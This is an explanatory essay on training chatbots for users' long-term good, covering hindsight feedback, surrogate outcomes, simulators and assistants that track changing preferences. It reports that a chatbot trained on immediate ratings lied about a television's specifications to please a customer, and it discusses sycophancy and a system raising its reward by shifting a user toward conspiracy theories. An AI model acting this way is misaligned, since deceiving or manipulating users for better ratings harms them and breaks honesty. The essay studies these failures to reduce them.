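There is better evidence for using a chatbot to prepare for human contact. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half then used AI to prepare for it, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on both this experiment and the year-long survey, thinks it is reasonable for someone deprived of company to turn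 to a chatbot, provided it doesn't replace better forms of contact. It is not yet known whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who may also be the most vulnerable to further isolation.

### Socioaffective alignment

An AI companion, like a recommender system, can change what its user wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this effect is much stronger when the user sees the system as a social partner in a continuing relationship. The paper defines *socioaffective alignment* as how well an AI system behaves within the social and psychological world that it and its user create together.

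The essay is about the user's perception of a relationship, whether or not the AI feels anything. In human relationships, two people typically affect each other, neither could easily be replaced, and their shared past influences what they do next. An assistant that remembers its user and takes on more of their tasks may seem to have all these features. It is also always available. A blogger quoted in the essay, who fell in love with a chatbot, said it would never get tired or take longer to reply.

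Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas, all of them conflicts within one person:

- **Immediate or long-term wellbeing.** A companion can relieve loneliness tonight and leave someone no better off after a month. The trial of relationship-seeking chatbots fits this pattern, although it found no significant lasting harm from a friendlier manner either.
- **Autonomy.** People should be able to shape their own preferences, but the companion they use may affect the companion they want. The same trial found signs of this within a month.
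- **AI company or human bonds.** Time with a companion may replace time with people, or make people seem less understanding by comparison. It may also help someone who has nobody else to talk to, or who needs practice before calling an estranged brother.

The essay approaches these dilemmas through basic psychological needs. These include the sense of competence and autonomy that rose after the deactivation experiment, which an engagement score would leave out. But needs can also conflict. A housebound woman might feel more connected because of an AI companion and also depend on it more, and the framework gives no rule for weighing the connection against the dependence.

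## Training on feedback given after the outcome is known

Raters usually judge a chatbot's advice before anyone knows how it turned out. They could give their ratings later, but real outcomes can take months, and it is hard to justify letting people follow bad advice so that they can rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the outcome and collecting the rating once the rater has seen it, a method called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. *Hindsight feedback* is the general term for a rating that someone gives after the consequences of an AI's advice are known or simulated.

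### A false promise about a television

In one test case, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the shop's chatbot can see the specifications. Option A is 8K and costs $1,860, option B has no stated resolution and costs $1,010, and option C is 8K and costs $1,438. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B was 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

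The *foresight value* of advice is how much a person expects to gain from it when they rate it, and its *hindsight value* is how much they actually gain. Suppose an 8K television is worth $2,000 to the customer, one that isn't 8K is worth $800, and B turns out not to be 8K.

| Advice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy C" (true) | 2,000 − 1,438 = $562 | $562 |
| "B is 8K, so buy B" (false) | 2,000 − 1,010 = $990 | 800 − 1,010 = −$210 |

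The false promise looks $428 better than the honest advice at the checkout, but $772 worse once the customer has the television at home.

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility after a conversation that ends at step k as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to k + N,

where sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the person does, θ stands for their preferences and γ is a discount factor. Foresight value is the average of U over what the person believes about the world after the conversation. For training, hindsight value is the average of U over the predictions of a *world model*, a system that simulates consequences, so it is strictly an estimate of what the person will get. A chatbot can change the customer's beliefs about option B by talking. It can't change the world model's prediction, provided that engineers leave the conversation out of the world model's input.

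### How the training works

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Engineers draw a customer with a requirement and a set of products.
2. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
3. The customer, who may be a second language model, buys something or leaves.
4. The world model simulates the consequence, such as a television that isn't 8K.
5. An evaluator who has seen both the conversation and the consequence compares this episode with another and picks the better one.
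6. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the preferred episode, either through a reward model or directly from the comparisons.

Ordinary RLHF skips the fourth step. Liang and colleagues tried two versions of this step: *partial hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns only some of what a customer could find out, and *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator learns all of it.

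Keeping the world model separate removes the incentive to create false hopes, even if its predictions are sometimes wrong. Those errors can still cause harm. For example, if the world model always predicted that an extended warranty would pay off, the chatbot could score well by selling warranties.

### Results with simulated and human shoppers

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to sell products, recommend restaurants and advise on online courses, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. A larger Llama model served as customer, world model and judge. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. A purchase that met the requirement scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so option C would score 1 and option A about 0.77.

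In the shop, Llama-2-7B trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. When it was trained with partial hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small model acted as its own world model, so a rough simulator provided most of the benefit. A utility of 0.18 is only slightly better than the 0 customers would have got by leaving the shop.

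The human study had 200 participants in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

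| Average result | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their first ratings would have seen almost no difference. The later differences are large, but the setting favoured the method. Participants weren't spending their own money, the whole session took about five minutes, and the outcome came from a table of product features, so nobody had to predict it.

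Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback in the shop and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Hindsight training improved its score only from 0.685 to 0.667 on a test of how much its answers shifted to suit a user's stated preferences, where lower is better. This smaller change may matter more for the man who shouted at his sister, since no product table lists the right answer in his case.

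### What the theory proves

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater needs to see. Let D be the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the comparison between two chatbots differs from a comparison over the whole future by at most

γᴺ⁺¹D/(1 − γ).

This shrinks as N grows, so with enough hindsight, a rater who chooses according to the standard formula behind reward models will express nearly the same preferences as one who could see everything.

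How much hindsight is enough depends heavily on γ. If each step is one day, D is 1 and γ is 0.99, two chatbots can differ by at most 100 points over the whole future. After a month of hindsight, up to 73 of those points can still depend on later events. After a year, only 2.5 can, because a day one year away counts for less than 3 per cent as much as today. If γ is 0.999, that day counts for 69 per cent as much as today, and up to 693 points out of 1,000 can still depend on events after the first year. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who care most about their long-run wellbeing. These figures are worst cases, though, and less hindsight may be enough when problems appear early, as a television's faults usually do on the first evening.

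The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the person's preferences θ stay the same. The bound also has no term for errors in the simulator's predictions.

### Going back to users

Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users again once they have acted. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that alignment should be measured this way, and they built a browser extension called BITE to do it. When a user talks to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or relationships, BITE asks them to rate the conversation. It then checks the emails they open in Gmail. If an email is on the same topic and more than half of the distinct words across the two texts appear in both, BITE shows the user the old conversation and asks for new ratings.

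In a two-week study, eight people rated 71 chatbot conversations twice, with an average of 44 hours between ratings. Their trust in the reply changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. But another raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading some research papers.

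This is weak evidence that later ratings are generally lower. Of the five qualities rated, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and all the ratings came from the same eight people. The repeated surveys also seem to have affected participants, since one said they had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her.

The method can also miss the outcomes that matter most. An email confirming a hotel booking doesn't show that the traveller followed the chatbot's advice, and some outcomes, such as a sister no longer answering the phone, don't generate an email. Homework made up 69 per cent of what BITE captured. Gebreegziabher and colleagues collected ratings but did not train a model on them, so it is not yet known whether training on such ratings would produce a better model.

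### Predicting late results from early ones

Two days is too soon to judge a change of career. When results take years, researchers often use a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a late one. In cancer trials, for example, tumour size can stand in for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

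The method uses two groups of people. For the first group, researchers already have both the early measurements and the long-term outcome, and they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the measurements. The second group is in a new experiment, and researchers have only its early measurements. They put these into the regression and compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who didn't.

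Suppose a developer wants to know how a chatbot's advice about family quarrels affects how close people feel to the relative a year later, on a ten-point scale. With invented numbers, older records might give

predicted closeness = 3 + 2a + 0.5c,

where a is 1 if the person apologised within a week and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of phone calls in the first month. If a new chatbot raises the share who apologise from 50 to 75 per cent, and the average number of calls from 4 to 4.4, the predicted gain is 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 points.

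Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. The programme raised the average employment rate by 11.7 percentage points over the first year and a half, but by only 6.4 points over nine years. Assuming that the early gain would last would have greatly overestimated the long-term effect. A surrogate index fitted on 13,725 people from three other places in California predicted a nine-year gain of 6.1 points from the same year and a half of data, but only 1.1 points from three months of data. The researchers could tell which prediction to trust only because someone had followed the people in Riverside for nine years.

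Businesses have had some success with the method too. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, predictions from a surrogate index matched the effect on 18-month revenue. Targeting customers based on their early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

The prediction depends on three assumptions. People must have received the treatment at random, or as good as at random. The early measurements must capture every route by which the treatment affects the outcome. And the link between early and late measurements must be the same in both groups.

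A chatbot that drafts apologies for its users could easily violate these assumptions. The formula would predict closer families because more people would apologise, but the older records came from people who wrote their own apologies. Considerate people may also be more likely both to apologise and to stay close to their relatives, in which case the 2 in the formula overstates the effect of an apology. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such hidden common causes can lead to a *surrogate paradox*, for example when a change increases engagement in the short term but reduces retention in the long term.

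Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment with adverts on the music service Pandora, in which predictions from non-experimental data were sometimes wrong even about the direction of the long-term effect. They also point out that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, which violates the second assumption. The same applies to a chatbot that someone uses for years.

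Predicting results a few weeks ahead is easier, but it can still miss improvements. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the Netflix tests mentioned earlier, whose results at two weeks and two months agreed closely. The two-week predictions would have identified only 65 to 79 per cent of the changes that had a clear benefit after 63 days.

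Developers can reduce these problems by running some long experiments and refitting the formula. If they trained a chatbot on the formula's predictions, they would need to do this regularly, because optimising for an early measurement weakens its link to the outcome.

### Finding the reply that made the difference

Suppose the man and his sister are close again a year after the quarrel. Since then he has had a hundred conversations with the chatbot, but he has also talked to his mother and changed jobs. It is hard to say which of the chatbot's replies, if any, training should reward.

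Engineers face a smaller version of this credit-assignment problem when they train AI agents. An agent may take a hundred or more turns to finish a task, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers. If the agent is scored only at the end, a mistake on turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of sound decisions after it. After a task ends, a recent method called *RELACE* (2026) adds the final result to the model's input and recalculates how likely the model would have been to take each action it took. It then divides credit among the actions based on the change in those probabilities. Zhang cautions that scores derived from a model's own probabilities are only proxies for an action's real effect until someone checks them by experiment.

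The cleanest way to check what an action at turn three contributed is to restore everything exactly as it was before that turn and try something else. If engineers do this repeatedly, the average difference in results is an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution. They can do this with a piece of software but not with a family, because they can't return people to an earlier state.

Saved text is a poor substitute, and Zhang proves that it may not show even whether an action helped or did harm. For example, a voice assistant might tell half its users to ring an estranged relative at once and the other half to wait, depending on their tone of voice, which the log doesn't record, and everyone might be reconciled. Perhaps those who rang would have failed if they had waited, while the others would have succeeded either way. Telling everybody to ring would then work for all of them, and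 telling everybody to wait would work for only half. But the logs would be identical if those who waited would have failed by ringing and those who rang would have succeeded either way, in which case waiting is the better general advice.

Randomly assigning users to different advice solves this problem for average effects, but detecting small effects requires many users. A common rule of thumb is that an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which is more than most changes to social media rankings have on life satisfaction, requires about 6,400 people per group. If that effect were spread evenly over a hundred conversations, detecting the effect of one conversation would require about 64 million people per group.

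Long-term results are therefore better suited to choosing between two versions of a chatbot than to scoring individual replies. The limitation is mostly an engineering problem that larger experiments or better statistics would ease. No method can show how this man's year would have gone without the advice, but training needs only estimates of average effects.

### Simulating the course of a life

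A good enough simulator would make the long wait unnecessary. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, give reason to doubt that we will have one soon. They used surveys of about 2,100 American families, conducted between a child's birth and age nine, to predict 484 facts about each family when the child was fifteen. They had more than 15,000 variables available and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

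The median R² was 0.03, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the selected models did no better than that guess. Height and household income were fairly predictable, but most outcomes were not, and a regression on a single variable usually did almost as well as the best model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods, and suggest that newer methods or larger datasets might improve the predictions.

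One newer method looks more accurate. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted both the next major event and the person's age when it happened in 35.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the next-best model. Accuracy was lower for people in their twenties, who often ask for advice about careers and partners.

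A simulator can be useful without predicting individual lives well, as long as it can predict which of two replies leads to better results on average. Drug trials establish average effects in the same way, even though doctors can't foresee how each patient will respond. But the German model learned which events tend to follow one another, which may differ from what would happen if somebody took a piece of advice. People who start therapy may go on to have more crises than people who don't, because they were already struggling. A simulator trained only on this pattern could give a chatbot a lower score for recommending therapy. Randomised trials of advice with long follow-up could supply the missing data, so this too is largely an engineering problem, although nobody knows how much of a life is down to chance.

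Even with a perfect simulator, a reward model could learn to favour the worse action if raters saw only one outcome of each action at a time. Suppose that confronting a manager has a 95 per cent chance of a small benefit, worth 1, and a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, worth −50, while saying nothing is worth 0. Confrontation is worth −1.55 on average, yet it has the better outcome in 95 per cent of comparisons, so a reward model trained on those comparisons would favour it. Engineers could fix this by showing raters the whole range of outcomes, or by asking them how good each outcome is instead of which is better.

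### Ratings from a changed person

Liang and colleagues use the same preferences θ before and after the outcome. This is reasonable for televisions, since a customer who wants 8K on Monday will normally still want it on Friday, but less so for advice about careers, beliefs or relationships, which can change what the person wants. Leaving the conversation out of the world model stops a chatbot from distorting predictions of what will happen, but not from changing how the person will judge it. Training on the later rating then comes close to the final-reward objective, under which a system can increase its reward by converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

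Simulated raters don't avoid the difficulty, because engineers must give them either the person's original preferences, which risks lock-in, or the later ones.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully tell whether a revised rating reflects better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as foreseeable once it is known. Developers could partly address this by recording what people want before they get advice, randomising the advice and measuring how far their preferences move. Waiting longer wouldn't necessarily help, because it reveals more of the outcome but also gives the person more time to change.

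Suppose an adviser records the academic's values before he moves to Sweden. Five years later, he gives his life as a fiddler a rating of 9, but by the standards he held in Oxford it would be a 3. Both ratings could be accurate, and a developer would still have to choose which one to train on. That choice is ethical, so the developer can't settle it by collecting more data or building a better simulator.

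The adviser could ask the academic before he moves what would count as success. This works well for buying a television, and for the newcomer's ten-week class, where she can say in advance that she hopes to make one friend. But the academic may reasonably reply that he doesn't know yet, because he expects the move to change his idea of a good life.

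## Assistants that keep up with a user's changing preferences

The academic can't say in advance what he will value in Sweden, but an assistant could update its record of his preferences while he lives there. A plain average of all his ratings would update slowly, because each new rating is a smaller share of the total. Engineers can speed this up by giving older ratings less weight.

### The cost of forgetting quickly

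Suppose an assistant gets one rating a week and multiplies the weight of every older rating by γ each week. A rating from k weeks ago then has a weight of γᵏ. If the user's preferences change suddenly after a long history, the ratings made since the change make up 1 − γⁿ of the total weight after n weeks. They reach half of the total after about seven weeks if γ is 0.9, and after about 34 weeks if γ is 0.98.

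The faster setting has less data to average. A weighted average of this kind is about as precise as a plain average of

(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

ratings, which is 19 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.98. Imagine a woman who prefers swimming to climbing by half a point on average and rates both every week. Her ratings vary by about 2 points (one standard deviation) with the weather and how well she slept. If they follow a normal distribution, climbing will have the higher average about 22 per cent of the time at 0.9, but only 4 per cent of the time at 0.98. The faster assistant will often suggest the wrong activity to someone who hasn't changed, and the slower one will lag for months behind someone who has.

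The settled newcomer's app needed sixty lower ratings before it stopped recommending meet-ups. If the weight of each earlier rating were multiplied by a discount factor at every new meet-up, the app would need 13 lower ratings with a factor of 0.9 and 36 with a factor of 0.98. But discounting also reduces the weight of preferences that will return. With a weekly factor of 0.9, a summer cyclist's ratings have only about 6 per cent of their original weight six months later.

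Data also go out of date at different speeds. *WASP* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, tested how well a model predicted a person's writing from an earlier sample, using product reviews and abstracts. In both data sets, the person's most recent writing helped most, though by a small margin. Measured by the improvement over a sample from somebody else, their oldest writing was about half as useful as their newest in one data set and less than a tenth as useful in the other. A single factor for discounting old data is therefore unlikely to suit everything an assistant knows about a person.

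### Giving recent comparisons more weight in training

Developers can apply the same discount to the comparisons they use to train chatbots. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a chatbot on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO gives every comparison the same weight, so if raters' preferences have changed, the old comparisons simply contradict the new ones. The adapted method minimises

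−Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log Pᵢ,

where T is the present, tᵢ is the date of comparison i, and Pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the choice the rater made.

Son and colleagues tested this on a small model, Llama 2, with simulated changes. In one test, they gradually shifted the answers to an opinion survey from American ones to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones over 100 time steps. The adapted method predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. In other tests, they switched from one automatic rater to another partway through the data. When the switch came late and reversed most of the comparisons, the gap reached 20 percentage points. The two methods did equally well when nothing changed. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

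A *sliding window*, which drops everything older than a fixed age, was about as accurate as discounting in a simpler simulation but needed more training. Discounting still uses some information from the old comparisons.

In theory, developers should set γ to 1 − √(B/dT), where d is the number of parameters and B is a limit on how far preferences drift over the T steps. If B is four times as large, the system should forget twice as fast. But developers don't know B for real people. In one experiment, the researchers set γ using the date of the change, which a developer wouldn't know either. Drift also slows learning. For a given B, halving the guaranteed limit on the error takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for stable preferences.

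Son and colleagues acknowledge that their model stops learning once developers release it, so future users get a model fitted to past preferences. It also follows the preferences of raters as a group, but one user's preferences may change in a different direction. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds time decay to training for multi-turn conversations, where a user's later messages may supersede earlier ones.

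### A memory that the user can correct

An assistant can also keep a separate record for each user, written in ordinary words. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called PAHF that stores short notes, such as a person's favourite drink. It searches these notes before acting. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks the user one question. If it then does the wrong thing, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains anything worth keeping. If so, the agent merges the new information into a similar note or adds a new one. The earlier work on hindsight feedback, led by the same researcher, inspired this use of corrections.

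In one example, Kate says she likes Coke. When the agent brings her one, she says she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The next day it brings tea, but now she wants coffee. The agent had no reason to ask, because its note about her preference was clear and had been right the day before.

An agent that relies only on questions can therefore repeat the same mistake for a long time. Suppose the right choice switches once from A to B, at a random point in T tasks, and only the user's corrections would reveal it. The probability that the switch has happened by task t is t/T, so an agent that ignores corrections does best by choosing A for the first half of the tasks and B for the second. It will still be wrong about a quarter of the time on average, or 25 times in 100 tasks. An agent that updates its note after its first mistake will be wrong at most once.

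Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on 40 simulated users who asked a robot to fetch or put away objects at home or in an office, and 20 who asked a shopping agent to choose one of three products or none. After a first round of learning and testing, the researchers changed every user's preferences. In the robot tasks, they reversed the reasoning behind each preference, so a man who drank herbal tea when drowsy because he believed in rest now wanted an energy drink. They also reshuffled which product features each shopper liked. The agents then had another round of learning and a final test without feedback.

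| Success rate (%) | Robot, before change | Robot, after change | Shop, before change | Shop, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Memory with questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Memory with corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the robot tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after preferences changed than an agent with no memory, because it relied on its old notes and rarely asked. Nearly all the recovery in these tasks came from corrections, and PAHF's half-point advantage over corrections alone is too small to mean much. Questions mainly helped by preventing early mistakes with new users.

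The shop results are harder to interpret because every agent with a memory did much better after the change than before it, which adaptation alone wouldn't explain. By the final test, the agents had received two rounds of feedback, and they may have learned from their notes which features to check.

PAHF also cannot handle inconsistent or mistaken feedback, such as when a frustrated user says they never want coffee again, though they may want it a few days later.

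Other tests suggest that memory is difficult even when users are consistent. *HorizonBench* (2026) gave 25 frontier models long conversation histories in which a life event changed a preference the user had stated earlier. Every model sometimes answered with the old preference. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real long-term dialogues, also found that models had difficulty with changing preferences.

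*DynamicMem* (2026) simulated 15 months of people's lives across 16 apps and compared five memory systems. None could both keep the facts that stayed true and replace those that changed, because whatever preserved stable facts tended to preserve outdated ones too. More than 93 per cent of failures came from what the memory system supplied rather than from the model using it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, warns against overcorrecting, because a wrong update can lead an assistant to overrule a preference the user still holds.

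### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Someone who used to like short replies and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting all the old data would weaken what the system knows about the user's preference for accuracy as well as length. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a system that forgets selectively.

PEARL chooses one of several candidate replies and learns only how the user rates that one. A small neural network predicts a rating, μ, for each candidate. The system also keeps a measure of uncertainty, σ, which is high for kinds of replies it has rarely tried with similar users. It picks the candidate with the highest value of

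μ + 4εσ,

where ε is a running average of its errors in predicting this user's ratings. After each rating, the new ε is 0.3 times the old one plus 0.7 times the latest error.

In an invented example, a short reply has a predicted rating of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a detailed one has 0.6 and 0.3. When ε is 0.05, the replies score 0.71 and 0.66, so the system gives the short one. But the user's taste has changed, and they rate it 0.1. This prediction error of 0.6 raises ε to about 0.44. With the same predictions, the replies now score 0.79 and 1.12, so the system tries the detailed one next.

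In similar earlier systems, uncertainty (σ) falls as ratings accumulate and never rises. PEARL raises σ again when it makes an unusually large error for a user, but only for replies with features like those of the one it got wrong. If a change affects about 5 of the network's 128 dimensions, a system that raised uncertainty equally across all 128 would have to add about 25 times as much for the same effect.

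The researchers tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models. After initial training, they reversed the ratings of randomly chosen users, so that each one's favourite reply became their least favourite. The table shows the results, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they reversed the ratings of half the users.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the best reply | 0.875 |
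| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Resetting all uncertainty when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| Updating and always picking the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Discounting everything by 0.99 per step | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| Never updating | 0.541 |

A discount of 0.999 had almost no effect, and 0.99 made the results worse. When the researchers reversed the preferences of three-quarters of the users, a system that never updated scored 0.480, which was worse than choosing at random. When no preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the simple updating method scored 0.684, so being ready for change lowered the score very little.

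The scores come from the tenth pass through the same set of conversations, and real users don't repeat their conversations ten times. On the first pass, the simple method was ahead when a quarter of users had changed, and there was no clear difference when half had. PEARL was clearly ahead only when three-quarters had changed. In another test, preferences changed over three passes and then settled. PEARL ended 0.036 ahead of the simple method, but selective forgetting contributed only 0.002 of that.

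### Simulated reversals and real lives

Reversing someone's ratings is a convenient test because the researchers know what changed and when. But few people come to dislike everything they used to like. In the PEARL experiment, a user who had favoured accurate replies would favour inaccurate ones after the reversal. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed the method for people who change in some respects but not others, so the experiment may understate the value of selective forgetting, or overstate how easily a system can detect an ordinary change.

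In real records, nobody knows which changes in behaviour reflect a change in preferences. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, studied the Amazon shopping histories of 99,355 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mix of categories they bought differed by 0.795 on average from one month to the next, and 92 per cent of the items in a typical month were new to the customer. Bae describes this as pervasive preference drift, but someone who buys a camera in May and a coat in June may have the same tastes throughout and simply not need another camera.

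Bae built a recommender that models the direction in which each shopper's preferences are changing. It was about as accurate as the best existing system, and removing any one of the parts that tracked change altered its main score by less than 2 per cent. Bae cautions that assuming a steady direction may worsen recommendations for people whose purchases follow the seasons.

### When the system causes the change

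Even with better tests, these methods would still follow a change in preferences regardless of whether it was good for the user or who caused it. Discounting older data protects people from lock-in, but it also removes the evidence of what they wanted before. If a feed converted Bob to conspiracy theories and multiplied the weight of its existing data by 0.9 each week, the data on his original preferences would have about 0.4 per cent of its original weight a year later. PAHF would likewise update its notes on Bob as soon as he corrected it.

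*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found, in a large randomised experiment on a real platform, that a temporary campaign meant to promote social good changed what users engaged with. The recommender learned from this behaviour and adjusted their feeds, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. If the system had adapted more slowly, the effect might have faded.

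Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when a model and its users keep changing each other. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates and users tend to pick the ones closest to their preferences. The developer trains the next model on these picks, sometimes mixed with fixed *reference data*, such as real photographs. The users' preferences then move slightly towards whatever the new model produces on average. In symbols,

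pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) wₜ + β φₜ₊₁.

Here pₜ(x) is type x's share of the model's output, p_ref(x) is its share of the reference data, and Hₜ(x) is greater than 1 if users pick x disproportionately often. The share of training data that comes from users' picks is η. The users' preferences are wₜ, the average features of the new model's output are φₜ₊₁, and β is how quickly users adapt.

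Suppose first that a developer uses no reference data, so η is 1. The model starts by producing equal numbers of dogs and birds, and users like dogs a little more, so each round multiplies the odds of a dog by 2.7. Even if nobody's preferences change, dogs make up 73 per cent of the output after one round, 88 per cent after two and 95 per cent after three. Seeing more dogs also makes people like them more, which speeds up the process.

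Wei and colleagues prove that any type of output can take over completely if it has distinct features and starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the users' preferences. Users then come to prefer that type. They would presumably be satisfied, but they would have been just as satisfied with another type if it had started with such a lead instead.

With enough reference data, the system instead reaches the same outcome from any starting point. The proof requires

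η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ),

and τ measures how sharply users distinguish between candidates. This is an extremely strict condition. Even if users choose almost at random, at least five-sixths of the training data must be reference data. At τ = 5, the value in the main experiments, users' picks could make up only about one in ten billion training examples. The constants are worst-case values, though, and far less reference data was enough in practice.

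In those experiments, an image model was retrained 20 times on ten types of picture, with a formula in place of real users. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When an even mix of real pictures made up 90 per cent of the training data, the output stayed close to even in both cases.

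The experiments provide less evidence about how people change than about how models change. The simulated users started with a strong preference for one type of picture, and β was only 0.01, so 20 rounds would have closed less than a fifth of the gap between their preferences and a fixed target. Wei and colleagues also treat all users as sharing one set of preferences.

A process that reaches the same outcome every time may still reach a bad one. The outcome depends largely on the developer's choice of reference data, and Wei and colleagues show how a developer can use that choice to steer it. They designed a mix that kept frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8 per cent of the output, although two-thirds of the training data still came from users' picks. For a personal assistant, the rough equivalent of reference data would be a record of choices the user made without the assistant's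 suggestions. If the assistant never updated that record, though, lock-in would return.

### Separating natural change from induced change

A company can find out how much a system is changing its users by randomly varying what it shows them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as scripted shows or films, which let the researchers isolate the effect of recommendations on what people chose.

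People may watch more films simply because films are easier to find, so a change in choices doesn't necessarily reflect a change in preferences. To look for a change in preferences, researchers would have to give every group the same options afterwards and see whether the difference in choices lasted. Suppose two groups rate opera at 4, and only one gets opera recommendations. If the ratings later rise to 7 in that group and 5 in the other, about 1 point of the first group's rise is natural change and the recommendations induced the other 2. This estimate is an average, so an assistant can't use it to work out why one particular user now likes opera. It is also hard to find a comparison group that no other recommender has influenced.

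Users may resist influence, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their preferences drifting. An assistant that took every ignored suggestion as a sign of dislike would misunderstand them.

### Asking before updating

An assistant that can't tell why a user's behaviour has changed can ask. If a woman stops booking her weekly climbing session, she may have lost interest, hurt her wrist or had a busy month. Only the first is a preference change, and she can usually say which in a few words. Her answer would let the assistant update quickly when her preferences change, without mistaking every break for a change in preference.

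An assistant can't ask the user every time a prediction fails. PEARL's test for an unusually large error was positive in about 40 per cent of interactions, and few people would put up with that many questions. The assistant could save its questions for changes that last several weeks or affect something important, such as whether it should stop suggesting that the user see their friends.

Her answers are less reliable when the assistant may have influenced her. She may not know that she lost interest in climbing because the assistant stopped suggesting partners. Keeping old notes would help. *TSUBASA* (2026), a paper on long-term memory for assistants, criticises systems that delete outdated preferences, because this hides how and why a person changed. It proposes reconciling old and new notes into a timeline instead. The woman could then see that she used to climb every week, that the suggestions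 stopped in March and that she stopped going in April. This wouldn't prove that the assistant was responsible, but it would give her a reason to try climbing again before the assistant recorded that she no longer liked it.

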